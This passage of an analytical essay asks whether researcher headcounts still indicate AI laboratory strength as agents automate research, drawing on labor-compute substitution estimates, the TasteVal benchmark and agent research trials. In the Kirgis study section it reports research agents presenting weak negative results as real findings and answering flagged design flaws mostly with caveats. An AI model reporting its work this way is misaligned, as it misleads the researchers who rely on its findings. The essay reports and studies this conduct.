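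Their alternative counts experiments near the size of the company's largest models, rather than raw computing power. These experiments cost more as models grow, so their price rose faster than wages even while chips got cheaper. This version gives an estimate of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labor achieves nothing without extra experiments.

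The disagreement is about whether small experiments are a good guide to large models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, imagines a technique that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one four times as efficient. A team limited to small runs might discard it. Davidson thinks such techniques only slightly weaken the case for a runaway acceleration, since companies probably measure their progress every few months. The techniques could matter more to a laboratory that is permanently short of chips.

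The data cannot settle the dispute. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs, which would make research compute nine times training compute. Using the wrong constant ratio would not change either estimate of σ, but changes in the ratio over the decade could. Such changes would affect the alternative version more, because it assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed.

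The baseline estimate also depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated them differently, it fell to 0.89. They call the results of their checks qualitatively similar, but this one moves the estimate from above 1, which indicates substitutes, to below 1, which indicates complements.

Nobody seems to have produced a better estimate since. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive. They suggest randomly assigning different amounts of labor and compute to research teams. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

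*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) simplifies by assuming that σ is exactly 1 and setting labor's weight in research at 0.7, because labor accounts for about 70% of American spending on research and development. Ten times the labor would then give five times the research effort. But AI laboratories spend unusually heavily on chips, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries are only about a third of the cost of developing a model. With a weight of one third, ten times the labor would give only 2.2 times the effort.

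Counts of researchers and counts of chips both leave out data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs. The experiments were tiny by frontier standards, but they suggest that a laboratory can improve a great deal through work that neither count would show.

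### Agents that choose experiments well

The best evidence that AI can replace scarce research skill comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026). *TasteVal* tests "experimental research taste", the ability to design experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. Each of its eight tasks sets a research problem, such as choosing training data, and allows 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip. The model or person being tested only proposes experiments and interprets the results. The same separate coding agent does the programming every time, so programming skill gives no advantage.

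Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same score with less than half the compute, a multiplier of 2.3, and cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert. The multiplier for leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

Choosing better experiments eases the bottleneck in the same way as owning more chips. If the small laboratory in the example above got 2.3 times as much from each chip and the large one did not, the small laboratory's effort with σ at 0.5 would rise from 0.49 to 1.08, slightly ahead of the large laboratory's. The 95% interval for the multiplier is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, which would put the small laboratory's effort anywhere from 0.56 to 1.95.

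In the same experiment, models' final scores relative to the experts', regardless of computing used, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Models are rapidly learning to reach a given result with less computing, but are improving more slowly at reaching better results. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks that give quick feedback and are easy to score, unlike much research.

### Agents that cannot tell when a question is answered

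*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing to write its own paper on each question. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers.

They rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and the directions they proposed closely resembled those of the human authors. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the model budget unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws in the research design, the agents mostly added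 caveats. A repeat of one study with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers had already answered the question their own way and knew an AI had written the papers. But they scored the papers so low that bias seems unlikely to explain the scores.

Recent reports by Anthropic and OpenAI on tests of their own models also show mixed results. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimization problem, but solve few complex debugging problems.

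These results are compatible with TasteVal. Jaffe and Sherburn gave the models a fixed problem and a score to improve, whereas Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide what evidence would answer the question and when to start again. Opus 5.5 is also newer than the model Kirgis and colleagues used, so some of the difference may be due to improvements in the models.

### Faster progress with a disputed cause

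If AI were already doing much of the research, progress should be speeding up, and by one measure it is. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) reports how badly OpenAI's models predict unseen text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain 2026), an analysis of 13 of those models for the evaluation group METR, finds that the error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast.

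The ratio is high partly because the earlier rate was so low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while OpenAI's models got much better through later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, where models learn to solve science problems and write code.

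Human researchers may also deserve most of the credit for recent progress. gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of spare computing power. On this account, the sudden jump in 2026 reflects human work since 2024. Another LessWrong writer, nostalgebraist, makes a similar argument about Anthropic in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. Anthropic's models began improving about twice as fast in late 2025, but OpenAI's had done the same in 2024, when it began training models to reason and before agents were much use, so Anthropic may just have been later.

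Evidence from inside the companies should settle whether headcount still matters, but little of it is public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Staff surveys are no substitute. In May, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's survey of model use for its small sample and its framing.

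Code output is also an ambiguous measure. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If engineers spent half their time on work other than coding, and that work were a strict bottleneck, even infinitely fast coding could only double their output. So either the other work was not a strict bottleneck, or much of the extra code is worth less. In a discussion of an analysis by METR's Thomas Kwa, one commenter described testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

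Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how close AI is to driving its own progress without more people or chips. They use an index of model ability on which Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Opus 4.7. Progress would keep accelerating on its own if each additional point made research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic staff say AI makes them four times as productive, which is very likely too high, but even that implies a gain of only about 9% per point. By this rough estimate, laboratories still need more people or chips to keep accelerating, so records of both still help indicate future strength. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising.

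### Reading a laboratory that hires less

Analysts have usually taken rising recruitment as a sign of growth, and in recent years that was reasonable. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. Automation could break the connection, because

staff needed = present staff × growth in research output × share of the work left to people.

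If a laboratory with 1,000 researchers triples its output while agents take over 80% of the work, it needs only 600 people. If agents take over half, it needs 1,500. So recruitment falls only when agents take over work faster than the laboratory expands. In the staff figures to 2025, expansion far outpaced any work taken over by agents, but those figures predate most of the growth in agent use and include sales and other staff.

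A fall in recruitment could mean that a laboratory is running out of money or that its AI agents are good enough to replace staff. Compute data can help tell these apart. A laboratory in financial trouble is likely to also cut its spending on chips, whereas one replacing people with agents needs more chips to run them. An analyst who sees falling recruitment and rising compute should at least consider that the laboratory is getting stronger.

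A laboratory's total compute alone does not show how much AI labor it has, because the same chips can run agents, test ideas, train models or serve customers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much laboratories spend on running AI for research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) compares the company's internal use of agents with the cost of human labor, and similar figures from other laboratories would be more useful than another count of their staff. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. Repeating those ratings each year would give a rough idea of how fast the human share is shrinking. Direct tests of AI may also fall short, because Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in a November update for METR that the abilities AI needs for research are growing fast and becoming harder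 to measure.

Conference counts are also harder to interpret when agents can help write the papers. Kirgis and colleagues list an AI-generated paper that scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop. They list another that people helped prepare and that its makers say was accepted at a leading language conference. They also note that when NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second try. If agents make papers easy to produce, laboratories can submit many more mediocre ones, and some will be accepted. The trackers would then credit people for agents' work.

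### Access to the best models

In a headcount, an engineer in Beijing and one in San Francisco each count as one researcher, even if one has much better AI agents. A laboratory that keeps its strongest model private can use it for research before anyone else. A company or government can also withdraw access to a model far faster than a rival can train new staff.

How much this matters depends on which TasteVal result is the better guide. If a laboratory's agents are six months behind and their efficiency at choosing experiments doubles every three months, each of its experimental chips does a quarter as much useful work as its rival's. If final scores matter more, the doubling time is 14.6 months, and each chip does about three quarters as much. Jaffe and Sherburn's trend may not continue, and nobody has shown that it applies to experiments on thousands of chips.

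The same dependence could make national strength change more suddenly. Cunningham and colleagues warn that if AI progress began to sustain its own acceleration, even small differences in technical skill between companies or countries could become large differences in what their AI can do. A talent tracker published more than a year after researchers submitted their papers would be a very poor way to detect such a change.

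### The reply from those who watch people

Defenders of talent data can accept that most research labor will come from chips and still argue that people matter more than before. Suppose again that only people can do 20% of the work. Before agents arrive, making those people twice as fast at that part speeds up the whole research process by 11%. Once agents do the rest ten times as fast, the same improvement speeds it up by 56%, because the work that needs human judgment now takes most of the time.

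Kirgis and colleagues' results suggest that the 20% might consist of knowing what would count as an answer, noticing that an approach has failed, and thinking of a better one. If gw is right about OpenAI, human research was also behind the most striking jump of 2026. In that case, an analyst would learn more from where fifty experienced research leaders work than from where 5,000 conference authors do.

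Under this argument, national headcounts still help predict future strength, because they include students and junior researchers who may become research leaders. But if laboratories give junior work to AI agents, fewer graduates will get the experience they need to become leaders, and the number of graduates will predict the number of leaders less well.

Tracking fifty people also requires much better records than tracking thousands. An error in one person's career record hardly affects a national share, but in a group of fifty it could hide the most important move. Nobody can be sure that the human share will stay at 20%, since choosing experiments seemed to be a human strength until models began to beat experts at it. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with newer models on more papers. If the original authors begin to accept the agents' work, the people-first view will lose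 its best evidence.
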